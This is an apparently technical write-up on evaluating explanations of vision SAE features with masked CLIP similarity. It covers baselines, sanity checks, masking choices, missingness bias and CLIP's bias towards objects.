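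Image encoders also place similar pictures close together, so the same thing could happen with visual features. The five top images for a random direction might all show boats, and the explanation "boats" would then get a high CLIP score. This is an inference from a study of neurons in a language model, and SAE features may be less prone to the problem because they are inactive on most inputs. Ferrando and colleagues used random directions as a control, but for their steering method. The corresponding control for the top-k method is to explain random directions from their own top images and score those explanations. If these scores are close to those of real features, a high score does not show that a feature represents the concept. Scoring on a second dataset from another source can also expose coincidences that run throughout the first.

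### Explanations that are too broad

Images that don't activate the feature matter most when an explanation is too broad. "Dog" fits every top image of the Dalmatian feature, but it also fits most of the other dog pictures in the ImageNet validation set, which has almost 6,000 of them across nearly 120 breeds. Like "animal" for the pet neuron, "dog" has perfect recall, but its precision is below 1%. A score on top images alone cannot show this low precision.

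CLIP can still give the precise word a higher score, because its cosine is graded. During training, a picture of a Dalmatian often shares a batch with pictures of other dogs, so a caption that names the breed distinguishes it better than one that only says "dog". Training should therefore place pictures of Dalmatians closer to "Dalmatian" than to "dog". This is an inference from the training method, not a measured result for feature explanations.

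CLIP similarity can identify the more precise explanation only under three conditions. First, someone has to score that explanation too, since a cosine of 0.24 for "dog" does not show that another text would score higher. Second, web captions must use the precise term often enough for CLIP to have learned it, which is likely for Dalmatians and less so for a rare breed of goat. Third, the visible patches must show what distinguishes the narrower category. If the feature is active only on a Dalmatian's nose, the mask hides the spots.

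CLIP scoring fails where the feature depends on a distinction that CLIP represents poorly or that has no common name, such as a dog facing left or a particular spacing of stripes. It can also favour an explanation that is too specific. If all five top images show Dalmatian puppies, "Dalmatian puppy" will probably score higher than "Dalmatian", even if the feature responds to adults just as strongly. CLIP gives the highest score to the text that best matches the visible images, which is the right text only if those images represent the feature well.

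### The sanity checks of Oikarinen and colleagues

Oikarinen and colleagues tested whether common metrics can detect explanations that are too narrow or too broad. They describe an evaluation with two lists, one of the unit's activation on each input and one of whether the explanation fits that input. A metric turns the lists into a score.

Both of their tests start from a correct explanation and damage its list of labels:

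- In the missing-labels test, each input that the explanation fits loses its label with a probability of one half, as if the explanation were too narrow.
- In the extra-labels test, random other inputs gain the label until about twice as many inputs have it, as if the explanation were too broad.

The score should fall both times. Oikarinen and colleagues count a fall only if it exceeds 0.001 on a 0-to-1 scale. A metric passes if the score falls for more than 90% of units in every version of the tests. They tested 18 metrics in eight settings with vision and language models, and also on simulated units that match a concept perfectly. Five metrics passed. The table shows the share of real units for which the score fell, for these five metrics and four that failed.

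| Metric | Missing labels | Extra labels | Passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | 98.7% | 0.0% | No |
| Precision | 45.7% | 99.8% | No |
| AUC | 95.0% | 59.2% | No |
| Correlation on top and random inputs | 87.8% | 60.3% | No |
| Correlation | 99.4% | 99.9% | Yes |
| Cosine similarity | 99.5% | 99.3% | Yes |
| AUPRC | 95.6% | 99.5% | Yes |
| F1 score | 93.7% | 99.8% | Yes |
| IoU | 93.6% | 99.8% | Yes |

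AUC is the chance that an activating input fits the explanation better than a non-activating one. AUPRC is the area under the precision-recall curve, and the F1 score is the harmonic mean of precision and recall.

The simulated units show why so many metrics fail. Suppose a unit is active on a share $\gamma$ of inputs and the extra labels double the number of inputs that the explanation fits. Recall stays at 1, precision and IoU fall to 0.5, and F1 falls to 0.67. Accuracy falls only to $1-\gamma$, which is 0.999 for a unit as rare as the Dalmatian feature, because most inputs neither activate the unit nor fit the explanation, and accuracy counts these as correct. SAE features are usually rare, so accuracy would barely fall for most of them.

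Oikarinen and colleagues repeated the extra-labels test with broader categories from WordNet, a hierarchy of word meanings, because errors in real explanations are not random. Some percentages changed considerably, but recall still scored 0%, and all five passing metrics stayed above 99%.

The masked CLIP score is not one of the 18 metrics, so what follows for it is an inference. Recall can be written as

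$$\text{Recall}=\frac{\sum_I b(I)\,c(I)}{\sum_I b(I)},$$

where $b(I)$ is 1 for the highly activating images and 0 for all others, and $c(I)$ is 1 if the explanation fits the image. Replacing $c(I)$ with the cosine between the explanation and the masked image gives the masked CLIP score. Changing $c(I)$ on any image outside the top k leaves the result exactly as it was. The masked CLIP score, like any other score computed on top images only, therefore fails the extra-labels test by construction.

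However, the test keeps the labels on the top images fixed, whereas a broader text also changes CLIP's cosines on those images. Another experiment in the paper suggests that this change helps. Oikarinen and colleagues measured how consistently each metric ranks correct explanations above incorrect ones for units with known concepts, where 1 is perfect. For an ImageNet classifier, recall scored 0.08 with the true labels and 0.58 with labels from SigLIP, probably because the true labels for "Dalmatian" and "dog" are the same on every top image of a Dalmatian unit, while SigLIP's often differ. Even with SigLIP's labels, recall scored well below the best metric, which reached 0.75.

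In the table, "cosine similarity" compares the list of activations with the list of labels, not an image with a text as CLIP's cosine does. "IoU" passes because Oikarinen and colleagues compute it over the whole dataset. Zhang and colleagues and Ferrando and colleagues instead compute the IoU score on the top five images. Their version can penalise a text that covers inactive parts of those images, but not "dog" for the Dalmatian feature, since "dog" and "Dalmatian" pick out the same animal in each picture.

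### Sampling beyond the top images

The simplest addition is to score images from the whole range of activations. *Circuit Insights* (Golimblevskaia, Jain et al., 2025) samples this way when writing explanations for language model features. It sorts a feature's activations into 20 bins and draws 100 examples, giving each example in a bin of $n_b$ examples the weight $1/n_b^{0.9}$. A bin with 10,000 weak activations then has only about twice the total weight of a bin with 10 strong ones, rather than a thousand times as much. The paper calls the bins quantiles, but quantile bins hold equal numbers of examples, so all the weights would be equal. For very skewed activations, it is better to divide the range of values instead.

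For the masked CLIP score, five to ten images from each of four or five activation ranges would be enough to show a trend across many features. If the score stays well above the baseline for random explanations even on weakly activating images, the explanation describes more than the strongest activations. The baseline has to be computed on images from the same range, because weakly activating images may have smaller masks, which can lower the cosine similarity for any text.

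Masking would blank out silent images completely, so the explanation should be compared with whole images, both active and silent. Oikarinen and colleagues name the cost of labelling as a main reason why studies with human raters measure only recall. CLIP mostly removes that cost. At the speed Hessel and colleagues measured, encoding 50,000 whole images takes about 13 minutes and only has to be done once. The cosines can then replace the labels in a metric that passes both tests. AUPRC is a sensible choice because it did best when SigLIP supplied the labels for the ImageNet classifier.

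Scoring whole images brings back the problem that masking was meant to solve, because a small trigger may hardly affect the cosine. CLIP's errors also have a large effect on the results for rare features. If CLIP ranks 1% of the other images above all 50 Dalmatians, about 500 wrong images come first, and precision is only 9% once the last Dalmatian is included. The result is therefore more useful for comparing two explanations of a feature than as an absolute grade.

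A few random images on which the feature is inactive are not enough to show that an explanation is too broad. The version of correlation that fails the tests uses 50 inputs, half from the most active 0.2% and half random. If an explanation covers twice as many images as it should, and the feature is active on one image in a thousand, 25 random images will include a wrongly covered one only about 2.5% of the time. Oikarinen and colleagues note that such a sample can work with a proper correction, which means weighting each image by the number of images it represents. A quicker check for breadth is to take the 50 images with the highest CLIP cosine to the explanation and count how many activate the feature. If the feature responds to a single breed and the explanation is "dog", most of the 50 would show other breeds, and the count would be close to zero.

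The last remedy is to plot the score against k instead of reporting it at a single value. With the invented cosines from above, and other dogs filling the places after the first 50, the two explanations of the Dalmatian feature give these curves:

| k | "Dalmatian" | "Dog" |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.270 | 0.240 |
| 50 | 0.270 | 0.240 |
| 100 | 0.225 | 0.235 |
| 200 | 0.203 | 0.233 |

The score drops after k = 50, where the images stop matching the precise explanation. Plotting the mean activation at each rank beside the score curve shows whether the feature stops responding there too. If it does, "Dalmatian" is the better explanation despite its lower score at k = 200. If the activation stays high, the feature responds to more than Dalmatians. A curve up to k = 200 needs 40 times as many masked images as a score with k = 5, so it is practical for a few hundred features but not for a whole SAE.

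## Masking images by activation

Masking removes the scene around the part of the image that activates the feature, but it also produces a kind of image that was rare in CLIP's training data. A researcher has to choose a threshold, a way of enlarging the mask and a fill for the hidden pixels, and each choice can change the score.

### Why whole images reward the wrong word

CLIP compresses an image into a single vector, which mostly reflects whatever is prominent in the image. If all five top images of the branch feature show birds in trees, "bird" will have a high cosine similarity with each, perhaps higher than "branch". Without a mask, the feature affects the score only through the choice of images. A bird feature and a branch feature could have the same five top images, and every text would then get the same score for both.

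*Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features* (Yamauchi, 2026) gives a similar example from image classification. Text-To-Concept, a method that matches whole images with text, explains a classifier's "cat" prediction with the word "cushions" because it picks up what dominates the image. To address this, Yamauchi isolates the neurons that contribute to the prediction before matching them with text. Masking selects pixels in a comparable way.

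In *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) asked people to describe SAE features from six vision models and used CLIP to compare each description with the feature's nine top images. They cropped each image to a 96-by-96-pixel square around the point that mattered most to the feature, rather than masking it. For one feature, "stingray" and "stingray's bulging eyes" both have a cosine similarity of 0.312 with the whole images. With the crops, "stingray's bulging eyes" scores 0.290 and "stingray" 0.261, so cropping lowers both scores but separates the two texts. Since the purpose is to compare explanations, a lower average after masking or cropping is not a bad sign in itself.

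Over all features, cropping made little difference, changing the six models' median scores by at most 0.006 compared with whole images. One likely reason is that many descriptions name the main object and so fit the crop and the whole image about equally well. Cropping matters most for features like the branch, whose trigger is not the main object, but a median over thousands of features can hide the effect on them.

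### Choosing the threshold

Under the above-zero rule that Ferrando and colleagues use, whether a patch counts as active for a feature also depends on the other features. Their TopK SAE leaves 25 of 8,192 features active at each patch, so a feature that ranks 26th is set to zero however strong it was. On average, a feature is active on 12.5 of Gemma 3's 4,096 patches per image, and on fewer than one of InternVL3's 256. A feature's top images will have many more active patches.

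A threshold of zero works less well in other cases. An SAE trained with a penalty on its activations can leave many small positive activations, and an ordinary neuron may be positive over much of every image. These cases need a higher threshold. Suppose a feature is active on 30 of an image's 576 patches: ten with an activation of 7, ten with 2 and ten with 1. The usual rules give quite different masks for this image.

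| Rule | Patches kept | Share of the image |
|---|---|---|
| Activation above zero | 30 | 5.2% |
| Activation at least half the maximum | 10 | 1.7% |
| Fewest patches that hold 90% of the total activation | 20 | 3.5% |
| The most active 10% of the image's patches | 58 | 10.1% |

The last rule fixes the visible area, so a difference in score between two features cannot come from the size of their masks. But here it includes 28 patches where the feature is inactive to reach that area, and for a feature that covers half the image it would hide most of the active patches. The quantile can also be computed over the whole dataset, for example as the value that only 0.5% of a neuron's activations exceed. This applies the same threshold to every image, but can leave some images with no visible patches.

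Keeping the patches that make up a given share of the total activation is reasonable for features with a long tail of weak activations, but the weak patches it removes may show something the explanation should cover. Keeping only the ten strongest patches tests the text against the places where the feature responds most strongly, much as a small k tests it against the strongest images.

### Enlarging the mask

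Copying each mask value to every pixel of its patch gives hard-edged blocks. Interpolating between patches gives smoother outlines but produces values between 0 and 1. Using these values directly dims the pixels near the edge, while thresholding them again can shrink an isolated patch.

Some researchers may prefer to widen the mask by a patch on each side to show a little of the trigger's surroundings. If the 30 active patches form a five-by-six block, the wider mask is seven by eight, or 56 patches, and the visible share of the image rises from 5.2% to 9.7%. For the branch feature, the extra patches might well include the bird's feet.

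The mask also has to line up with the picture that CLIP receives. CLIP's standard preprocessing shrinks the shorter side to 224 pixels and cuts out the central square. *Beyond Mean Foils* (Liu, Ye and colleagues, 2026), a study of which image regions CLIP relies on, applies the same steps to its object boxes. A subject model may instead squeeze the whole picture into a square. In a 640 by 480 pixel photograph, CLIP's crop discards a quarter of the width, so a feature active near the left edge could disappear completely. It is safer to apply the mask to the full picture and then resize it for CLIP without cropping. It also helps to look at a few masked images before scoring thousands.

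### Filling the hidden pixels

Zhang and colleagues black out the inactive patches in the images they give the explainer. Ferrando and colleagues do not name a fill colour. They tell their explainer that masking gives "the impression of a pixelated image", which describes only the blocks.

Two implementations of $I\odot M_i(I)$ can give CLIP different images, because the colour of the hidden pixels depends on whether masking happens before or after CLIP's preprocessing. This preprocessing subtracts an average colour from every pixel and divides by a standard deviation. Multiplying by zero before this step makes the hidden pixels black, while doing so afterwards gives them the average colour, a dull grey-brown.

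Filling the hidden part with black creates strong edges around the visible patches and may make the picture look like a night scene or an object in a studio. Grey and the average colour usually create weaker edges. Blurring the hidden part avoids large flat areas but preserves the colours and layout of the scene, so a blurred bird on a branch can still look like a bird even though the mask was meant to hide it.

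### Alternatives to blanking

A crop around the active patches contains no artificial pixels, and it enlarges the trigger. Cropping works best when the active patches lie close together. For a feature active in all four corners, a crop that includes every active patch is the whole image, while a crop around the peak leaves out three corners. Even a good crop contains background. The 96-pixel crops of Colin and colleagues cover about 18% of a 224-pixel image, more than three times the area of the 30 patches in the example.

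A heatmap overlay can work for an explainer, which can be prompted to ignore the colour, but CLIP doesn't take instructions. A green overlay on a photo of a bird could bring the image closer to texts about grass or leaves, without hiding the bird. CLIP can't be told to ignore a mask either, so it scores the masked blocks as part of the image.

Shtedritski, Rupprecht and Vedaldi (2023) found in *What does CLIP know about a red circle?* that a simpler mark, a red circle drawn around an object, directs CLIP towards that object without hiding the rest of the image. The circle suits whole objects better than the scattered patches of a branch feature, and the surrounding scene still contributes to the cosine similarity.

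*Alpha-CLIP* (Sun, Fang and colleagues, 2024) changes CLIP itself by adding an input channel that marks the region of interest and training the model further on pairs of regions and texts. It can take the activation mask as input and leave the image intact. However, its training regions mostly follow objects, so its behaviour on ragged groups of patches needs a separate check. Its cosine similarities are also on a different scale from CLIP's, so they need their own baselines.

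Liu and colleagues hide patches inside an unmodified CLIP without painting over any pixels, so they need no fill colour. A transformer's attention gives each patch a score and converts the scores into weights. They add minus infinity to the scores of the hidden patches in every layer, which makes the weights of those patches exactly zero, so no other part of the network can use them. The mask can be no finer than CLIP's own patches, which are coarse in ViT-B/32. Liu and colleagues also hide only one region of an image at a time, whereas an activation mask may hide 95% of the image.

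### How much of the image CLIP receives

The ViT-B/32 version of CLIP divides a 224-pixel image into 49 patches of 32 by 32 pixels. The 30 active patches in the example have the area of about 2.6 of them:

$$\frac{30}{576}\times 49\approx 2.6.$$

The visible part is spread over more CLIP patches than the two or three its area would fill. Each patch of the 24-by-24 grid is 9.3 pixels wide at this size, so a block of five by six measures about 47 by 56 pixels. Depending on its position, the block touches between four and nine of CLIP's patches and contains at most one of them completely. The others contain both image and fill. If the 30 visible patches are scattered, as they might be for thin branches, they can touch more than half of CLIP's 49 patches without filling any.

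ViT-L/14, which Ferrando and colleagues use, has 256 smaller patches. The same block covers the area of about 13 patches, with 6 to 12 entirely inside it. The visible share of the image is still 5.2%, but some patches now contain no fill. A larger version of CLIP is therefore better for features with small masks.

CLIP was trained on photographs and captions, so mostly blank images are far from its training data. Many segmentation systems propose regions, blank out everything else and use CLIP to classify what remains. In *Open-Vocabulary Semantic Segmentation with Mask-adapted CLIP* (2023), Liang, Wu and colleagues identified CLIP's poor performance on these masked images as the main bottleneck, and improved it by training CLIP further on masked regions paired with words from captions. Their regions follow the outlines of whole objects, so an activation mask that shows part of an object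 is probably a harder case.

Colin and colleagues' experiments are more reassuring about the size of the visible area. They rescored 4,470 descriptions using crops of 64, 128 and 160 pixels. The rank correlations with the scores from 96-pixel crops were 0.91, 0.97 and 0.95, and the order of the six models did not change. But a 64-pixel crop still covers 8% of the image and contains only natural pixels, so these results don't show that a 5% mask surrounded by black is equally safe.

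When masks leave little of each image visible, the cosine similarities for good and bad texts are probably closer together, because all of the masked images share a large blank area. A feature with a small visible area may then get a low score even if its explanation is perfect. Ranking features by raw score partly ranks them by visible area, so papers should report the mean visible share of the image beside the score.

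### What the blank area adds

Blanking a patch removes evidence, but it also changes the input in a way that can distort the model's predictions. Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) call this distortion missingness bias in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*. When they blacked out parts of photographs, a convolutional classifier often switched to unrelated classes, such as "crossword puzzle". Vision transformers were much less affected when the missing patches were dropped from the input. The attention method of Liu and colleagues follows the same principle.

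In the masked CLIP score, missingness bias would favour texts that describe the mask. "Grid of small squares" might score well on every masked image with many separate patches, whichever feature produced the mask. Explanations such as "mosaic", "fragments" or "isolated shapes on a dark background" are suspect for the same reason, particularly if the explainer also saw masked images. A random-explanation baseline detects only part of this bias, because most unrelated explanations do not describe masks. Scoring a few phrases that do describe masks on all features is a more direct test.

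The shape of a mask can also reveal an image's class, even after the pixels inside it are removed. Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022) show this in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, for tests that remove the pixels a classifier supposedly relies on. They reduce the leak by filling the removed pixels from their neighbours, with some noise, so that the border is harder to see.

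The shape of an activation mask can raise the CLIP score of a wrong explanation. If a feature responds to feathers, its mask may trace the outline of a whole bird. If it responds to the branches and foliage around a bird, the mask may leave a black hole in the shape of the bird. Either shape can raise the score for "bird". The effect should be stronger on Gemma 3's grid of 64 by 64 patches than on InternVL3's grid of 16 by 16, where such an outline is hardly recognisable. One can test for it quickly by replacing the visible pixels with flat grey, leaving the rest black, and scoring the explanation again. Any advantage over unrelated texts must then come from the shape.

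### Active patches and the evidence for them

Masking by activation relies on a feature being active where its trigger is, which is only roughly true in a transformer. Each attention layer moves information between patches, so by the middle of the network, the vector at a patch of sky can contain information about a bird next to it. If a feature is active at that patch, the vector there points partly in the feature's direction, but the pixels responsible may be in other patches.

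The distance can be greater for the features that Zhang and colleagues study, because the vision encoder has already mixed information between patches before the language model receives them. The language model then processes the patches in order, and each position can draw only on earlier ones, so information can accumulate towards the end of the sequence.

If mixing made locations much less precise, the overlap (IoU) between activation masks and the regions that explanations name should shrink in deeper layers. Zhang and colleagues analysed 100 features in LLaVA and found that the IoU instead rose, from 0.30 in the 8th layer to 0.31 in the 25th and 0.40 in the 32nd. Ferrando and colleagues, using top-k explanations written from masked images, found that it fell from 0.211 to 0.194 between the middle layer and the later one of Gemma 3's vision encoder. Neither result isolates the effect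 of mixing, because deeper features may be easier to name, which would raise the IoU even if their location became less precise.

Masks can also be imprecise because the feature itself is active outside the object it seems to represent. Liao and colleagues show an SAE feature for a park bench that is also active on the grass. They also measured the overlap between activation masks and coherent regions of the image. In layer 15 of Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the average overlap was 0.516, and training the SAE to match the regions raised it to 0.594. They attribute the stray activations to low-level similarities between patches. The feature may also respond to something the bench and the grass share, in which case "park bench" is an incomplete explanation and the mask is correct.

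An attribution map addresses the question of evidence more directly, by estimating how much each pixel contributes to the activation. Colin and colleagues use RISE, which blanks out random parts of an image many times and records the feature's activation each time. If $R$ is a random mask, the importance of pixel $p$ is the average activation over the masks that leave it visible:

$$A_i(p)=\mathbb{E}\big[a_i(I\odot R)\mid R(p)=1\big].$$

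A patch of sky that carries information about a bird would be active in the activation map but have low importance under RISE, because hiding the sky would leave the bird visible. However, RISE needs many runs of the subject model per image, and its blanked images can also cause missingness bias.

Attribution maps also differ between methods. Colin and colleagues compared RISE with HSIC, another method that perturbs the input. The strongest point of the HSIC map usually fell in a high-scoring part of the RISE map, with median scores between 0.89 and 0.95 on a scale where chance is 0.5. But when they used HSIC instead of RISE to grade where people expected a feature to be, the six models' scores fell by 0.06 to 0.14. The two maps match better at the peak than elsewhere, which favours a crop around the peak over a mask based on the whole attribution map. These comparisons do not include the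 SAE's own activation map, so they do not show how much it differs from either.

Anyone with access to the subject model can test the assumption for a given feature:

- Blank the pixels under the active patches and run the model again. If the feature stays active at those positions, its evidence lies elsewhere in the image.
- Keep only those pixels and run the model again. If the activation falls close to zero, the masked image lacks something that the feature needs, and a low CLIP score says little about the explanation.

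CLIP raises a similar problem when it scores the image. Liu and colleagues divided each picture into eight regions and selected the one whose removal most reduced CLIP's score for a target object. They kept only the selected regions that lay at least half inside the object's box and whose removal reduced the target's score by more than it reduced the average score of the other classes. Even so, removing the region reduced some other class's score by more than the target's in 64% to 65% of cases on COCO and 41% to 42% on VOC. Other objects in the picture explain little of this, since excluding every class annotated as present lowered the rates by less than 1.5 percentage points.

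COCO has 79 competing classes and VOC only 19, so part of the difference between the datasets may arise because a wrong word has more chances to score higher in COCO. Many of the margins are also small. With a required margin of 0.5 on CLIP's internal scale, or about 0.005 in cosine for a model that multiplies its cosines by 100, the rates fall to 35% to 36% and 12% to 14%. CLIP therefore still scores a wrong word higher for the visible object in many cases. This makes a masked score for "dog" more informative when compared with the scores for "cat" and "wolf" than with the average score of many unrelated words.

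### Explainers shown masks and explainers shown heatmaps

Ferrando and colleagues scored the top-k explanations from masks and from heatmaps on the same masked images. They also generated synthetic images from each explanation and measured how strongly the images activated the feature (synthetic activation) and how reliably they activated it more than random photographs did (AUROC). Each table cell lists the result for masks first and heatmaps second.

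| Encoder and layer | CLIP score | IoU score | AUROC | Synthetic activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, middle | 0.190 / 0.187 | 0.211 / 0.198 | 0.723 / 0.791 | 0.330 / 0.364 |
| Gemma 3, later | 0.188 / 0.187 | 0.194 / 0.186 | 0.782 / 0.857 | 1.453 / 1.609 |
| InternVL3, middle | 0.199 / 0.187 | 0.224 / 0.201 | 0.768 / 0.775 | 0.187 / 0.183 |

For Gemma 3, masks score higher than heatmaps on CLIP and IoU but lower on both synthetic measures. The comparison is less clear for InternVL3. Masks lead on CLIP by four times as much as in Gemma's middle layer, but the synthetic results are nearly level, with heatmaps slightly ahead on AUROC and masks slightly ahead on activation. Steering-informed top-k produces the same pattern in both models. The significance tests compare explanation methods within each column, so they do not show whether the differences between masks and heatmaps are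 significant.

The masked scores may be biased towards text written from masked images, because the explainer and CLIP then receive the same kind of input and any trace of the mask in the text can raise the cosine. The IoU score isn't independent confirmation, because it compares the explanation with the same activation masks. An explainer that sees only the active patches will tend to name things inside them, which raises the IoU score.

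Masks may remove context that helps an explanation score well on the synthetic-image test, in which an image generator turns the explanation into a complete scene. "Bird perched on a branch" is a poor description of a branch feature, but it will probably produce pictures of branches like those that activated the feature in ImageNet. "Thin, tangled lines", written from a heavily masked photograph, might produce an abstract drawing that doesn't activate the feature. Heatmaps let the explainer see that the lines are branches, which can make an explanation more accurate, but they can also lead the explainer to mention the irrelevant bird.

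Both effects could contribute. If lost context were the only cause, masked explanations should do clearly worse on the synthetic test for InternVL3 too, and they don't. The difference between the models may come partly from their patch sizes and partly from the use of different explainers. An InternVL3 patch covers 1/256 of the image, 16 times the share of a Gemma 3 patch, so each active patch includes more of the surrounding image.

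Scoring both sets of explanations on crops would help distinguish the two interpretations, since neither explainer was given crops. If the explanations written from masks still score higher, their lead does not come from a shared blank background. If the lead disappears, a paper should not use the masked CLIP score to choose between explainers given masks and explainers given heatmaps. An easier check is to remove words such as "pixelated" and "fragmented" from the explanations and score them again.

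### Contextual bias in numbers

The strongest evidence for masking the explainer's images is a count of explanations that show contextual bias. Ferrando and colleagues selected the 300 features with the largest difference in IoU score between steering and top-k explanations. Gemma 3 27B classified each explanation as "background", "animal" or "other". The table gives the share of features whose steering explanation was classified as "background" and whose explanation from the other method was classified as "animal".

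| Encoder | Explainer's images | Top-k | Steering-informed top-k |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | Masks | 7.7% | 4.0% |
| Gemma 3 | Heatmaps | 47.7% | 38.6% |
| InternVL3 | Masks | 6.3% | 4.3% |
| InternVL3 | Heatmaps | 41.7% | 39.0% |

The 47.7% figure is uncertain. Ferrando and colleagues list it beside a count of 125 features, but 125 of 300 is 41.7%, and 47.7% would require 143. The count may be a copying error, since the main text repeats 47.7% and the table also gives 125 for InternVL3, where it matches the percentage. The supplement to the published version omits this table, so it can't be used to check the count. With either figure, heatmaps produced the animal description at least five times as often as masks.

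The rates don't apply to features in general, because the 300 features come from the cases where the two methods disagreed most about location. They are about 4% of the 7,690 features that were ever active in the Gemma 3 SAE. Steering has a rate of 0% because the count includes only features that steering described as background, so this is not evidence that steering avoids the bias. The same model wrote the Gemma explanations and sorted the features.

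Even with these limits, the gap between masks and heatmaps is large enough to matter. It also shows why good results on synthetic images do not rule out contextual bias. An explainer that sees a bird next to a highlighted branch may name the bird, and generated pictures of the bird will often include the branch that activates the feature. The masked CLIP score should penalise this mistake if the bird is outside the mask and its outline does not reveal it.

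### Controls

The most useful control is to score the same text on three versions of each top image: whole, masked, and inverse-masked (only the inactive patches visible). These invented mean cosines illustrate possible results for the branch feature.

| Text | Whole | Masked | Inverse-masked |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Thin, tangled branches" | 0.225 | 0.200 | 0.185 |
| "Bird perched on a branch" | 0.290 | 0.195 | 0.270 |
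| An unrelated explanation | 0.170 | 0.160 | 0.165 |

On whole images, the bird sentence scores much higher than the branch text. On masked images, which show only the active part, the two score almost the same, so a paper that reported only these scores might call both acceptable. But the branch text scores 0.015 higher on the masked images than on the inverse-masked images, which show the rest, while the bird sentence scores 0.075 lower. The unrelated text scores 0.005 lower, presumably because the inverse-masked version shows more of the image. Subtracting this effect gives differences of 0.020 for the branch text and −0.070 for the bird sentence.

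The difference between masked and inverse-masked scores is an unfair measure for some features. If a mask covers half of a brick wall, "brick wall" fits both versions, so the difference is close to zero even though the text is right. If the mask is small, the inverse-masked image is almost complete, and CLIP handles it much better than the masked image. A fairer comparison is with the same mask moved to another part of the image, which keeps the visible area and outline but changes the content. A correct explanation should score higher under the original mask, unless the moved mask lands on more of the same material.

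The choice of threshold and fill also needs checking. Three thresholds (above zero, 90% of the total activation and half the maximum) and three fills (black, average colour and blur) give nine versions of each image. For 200 features with five images each, this makes 9,000 images, which would take a little over two minutes to process at the speed Hessel and colleagues measured. The absolute scores will differ between versions, so the figure to report is how often the same explanation scores highest. If "branches" scores higher than "bird" with a black fill but lower with a grey one, the masked CLIP scores don't show which explanation is better.

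## What CLIP favours and what it misses

The score depends on what CLIP learned to do with pixels as well as on which pixels the mask lets through. Most of CLIP's biases come from what the web captions in its training data include and omit. Scores are only informative in comparison, so the harmful biases are those that affect some explanations more than others, and a bias that lowers every cosine by the same amount does little harm.

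### Why objects outweigh attributes

A holiday photograph might be captioned "our dog on the beach", which leaves out the colour of the dog, the texture of the sand and the number of clouds. During training, CLIP's image encoder has to place the photograph near its caption without seeing the caption. It does best by encoding what captions usually mention, which is one or two prominent objects. Schrodi, Hoffmann and colleagues (2024), in *Two Effects, One Trigger*, call this difference in detail between images and captions "information imbalance" and argue that it causes CLIP's bias towards objects.

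They measured the bias in 98 models, including versions of CLIP and of SigLIP, which learned with a different loss. Let $s^+_{\text{obj}}$ be the mean cosine between images that show the same object and $s^-_{\text{obj}}$ the mean between images that show different ones, with the same notation for attributes. The measure is

$$\text{MOAD}=\tfrac12\big[(s^+_{\text{obj}}-s^-_{\text{obj}})-(s^+_{\text{att}}-s^-_{\text{att}})\big].$$

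A positive value means that sharing an object makes two images more alike than sharing an attribute does. Most models had positive values, but those trained on large datasets had smaller ones.

Attribute words are more frequent than object words in the captions of LAION-2B, a web dataset of over two billion images, so word frequency does not explain the bias towards objects. The bias depends on how likely a caption is to mention something that the image shows. Schrodi and colleagues tested this with synthetic images of digits that varied in colour, thickness and other properties. They trained five models, each on captions that always named one property and named another only by chance. Every model became biased towards the property its captions always named.

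Suppose a feature responds to wet fur and its top images all show wet dogs. "Dog" will probably score higher than "wet fur", even on masked images if the mask leaves enough of the dog visible. A stronger encoder is a safer choice than one with a low object bias. Schrodi and colleagues found that models that recognised objects better also tended to recognise attributes better, but they found no clear relation between object bias and accuracy on attributes.

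### Results by type of concept

Zhang and colleagues report their scores separately for six types of concept. LLaMA-3.1-70B assigned the types based on the explanations, so a colour feature with the explanation "apples" would count as an object. The researchers also asked GPT-4o and human experts whether explanations were consistent with the active regions. In the table, the order of the types is the same for agreement as for the scores.

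| Type | CLIP, random images | CLIP, top images | Lead | IoU score | GPT-4o agrees | Humans agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scene | 18.1 | 24.4 | 6.3 | 0.20 | 93% | 70% |
| Object | 18.2 | 24.0 | 5.8 | 0.19 | 84% | 85% |
| Part | 18.1 | 23.5 | 5.4 | 0.21 | 90% | 60% |
| Material | 18.1 | 24.1 | 6.0 | 0.39 | 95% or more | 95% |
| Texture | 18.4 | 20.9 | 2.5 | 0.21 | 85% | 80% |
| Colour | 19.6 | 20.3 | 0.7 | 0.10 | 92% | 60% |
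| All | 18.2 | 23.6 | 5.4 | 0.20 | 89% | 75% |

Colour explanations score barely higher on their features' top images than on random images. One possible reason is that many random images contain some red or blue. The higher baseline of 19.6 supports this, but it accounts for only 1.4 of the 4.7 points by which the lead for colours falls below the overall lead. The other 3.3 points come from lower scores on those top images, which the frequency of colours does not explain.

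Another possibility is that the colour explanations are worse. The experts accepted only 60% of them, but they accepted the same share of part explanations, which lead by 5.4 points. GPT-4o accepted more colour explanations than object explanations. The experts' figures are very uncertain. Each of the two experts judged 60 explanations, which probably means 20 judgements per type. An acceptance rate of 12 in 20 has a 95% interval from about 36% to 81%, and the true uncertainty is larger because both experts judged the same explanations.

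The evidence against CLIP is clearer for textures. Humans and GPT-4o both accepted texture explanations about as often as object explanations, yet the lead is less than half as large for textures. This is plausibly because the captions CLIP was trained on name things more often than they describe surfaces. *Toward a Holistic Evaluation of Robustness in CLIP Models* (2024) also found that CLIP has a shape bias, meaning its correct predictions depend more on an object's shape than on its texture. CLIP may therefore score "snake" higher than "scales" for a feature that responds to scaly surfaces.

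Yan, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Cross-Modal Alignment*, suggest a further mechanism. They measured whether each entry of CLIP's vectors is typically larger for images or for texts. Of two entries they picked at random from those larger for images, one responded to repeated patterns and the other to blue water scenes. If patterns and colours mostly occupy entries where text vectors are small, a text describing them would match the image only weakly, but two entries are weak evidence for this.

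*Color in Visual-Language Models* (2025) reports that CLIP labels coloured synthetic images correctly but rarely assigns white, grey or black. In a photograph, colour is only one of many things a caption might mention. Zhang and colleagues probably scored whole photographs, so masking might increase the lead for colours. Explanations such as "white fur" or "grey stone" may still score too low.

The IoU scores are also lowest for colours, but this is inconclusive because a detector that searches for objects may fail on the word "red" even when the explanation is right.

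Scenes have the largest lead, but this is consistent with the object bias. The lead compares one text on different images, while choosing an explanation means comparing different texts on the same images. *What Vision-Language Models 'See' when they See Scenes* (2021) made the second comparison and found that CLIP assigned a higher probability to descriptions of the objects in a scene than to descriptions of the scene itself. "Kitchen" can therefore score far above chance on a kitchen feature and still score lower than "oven".

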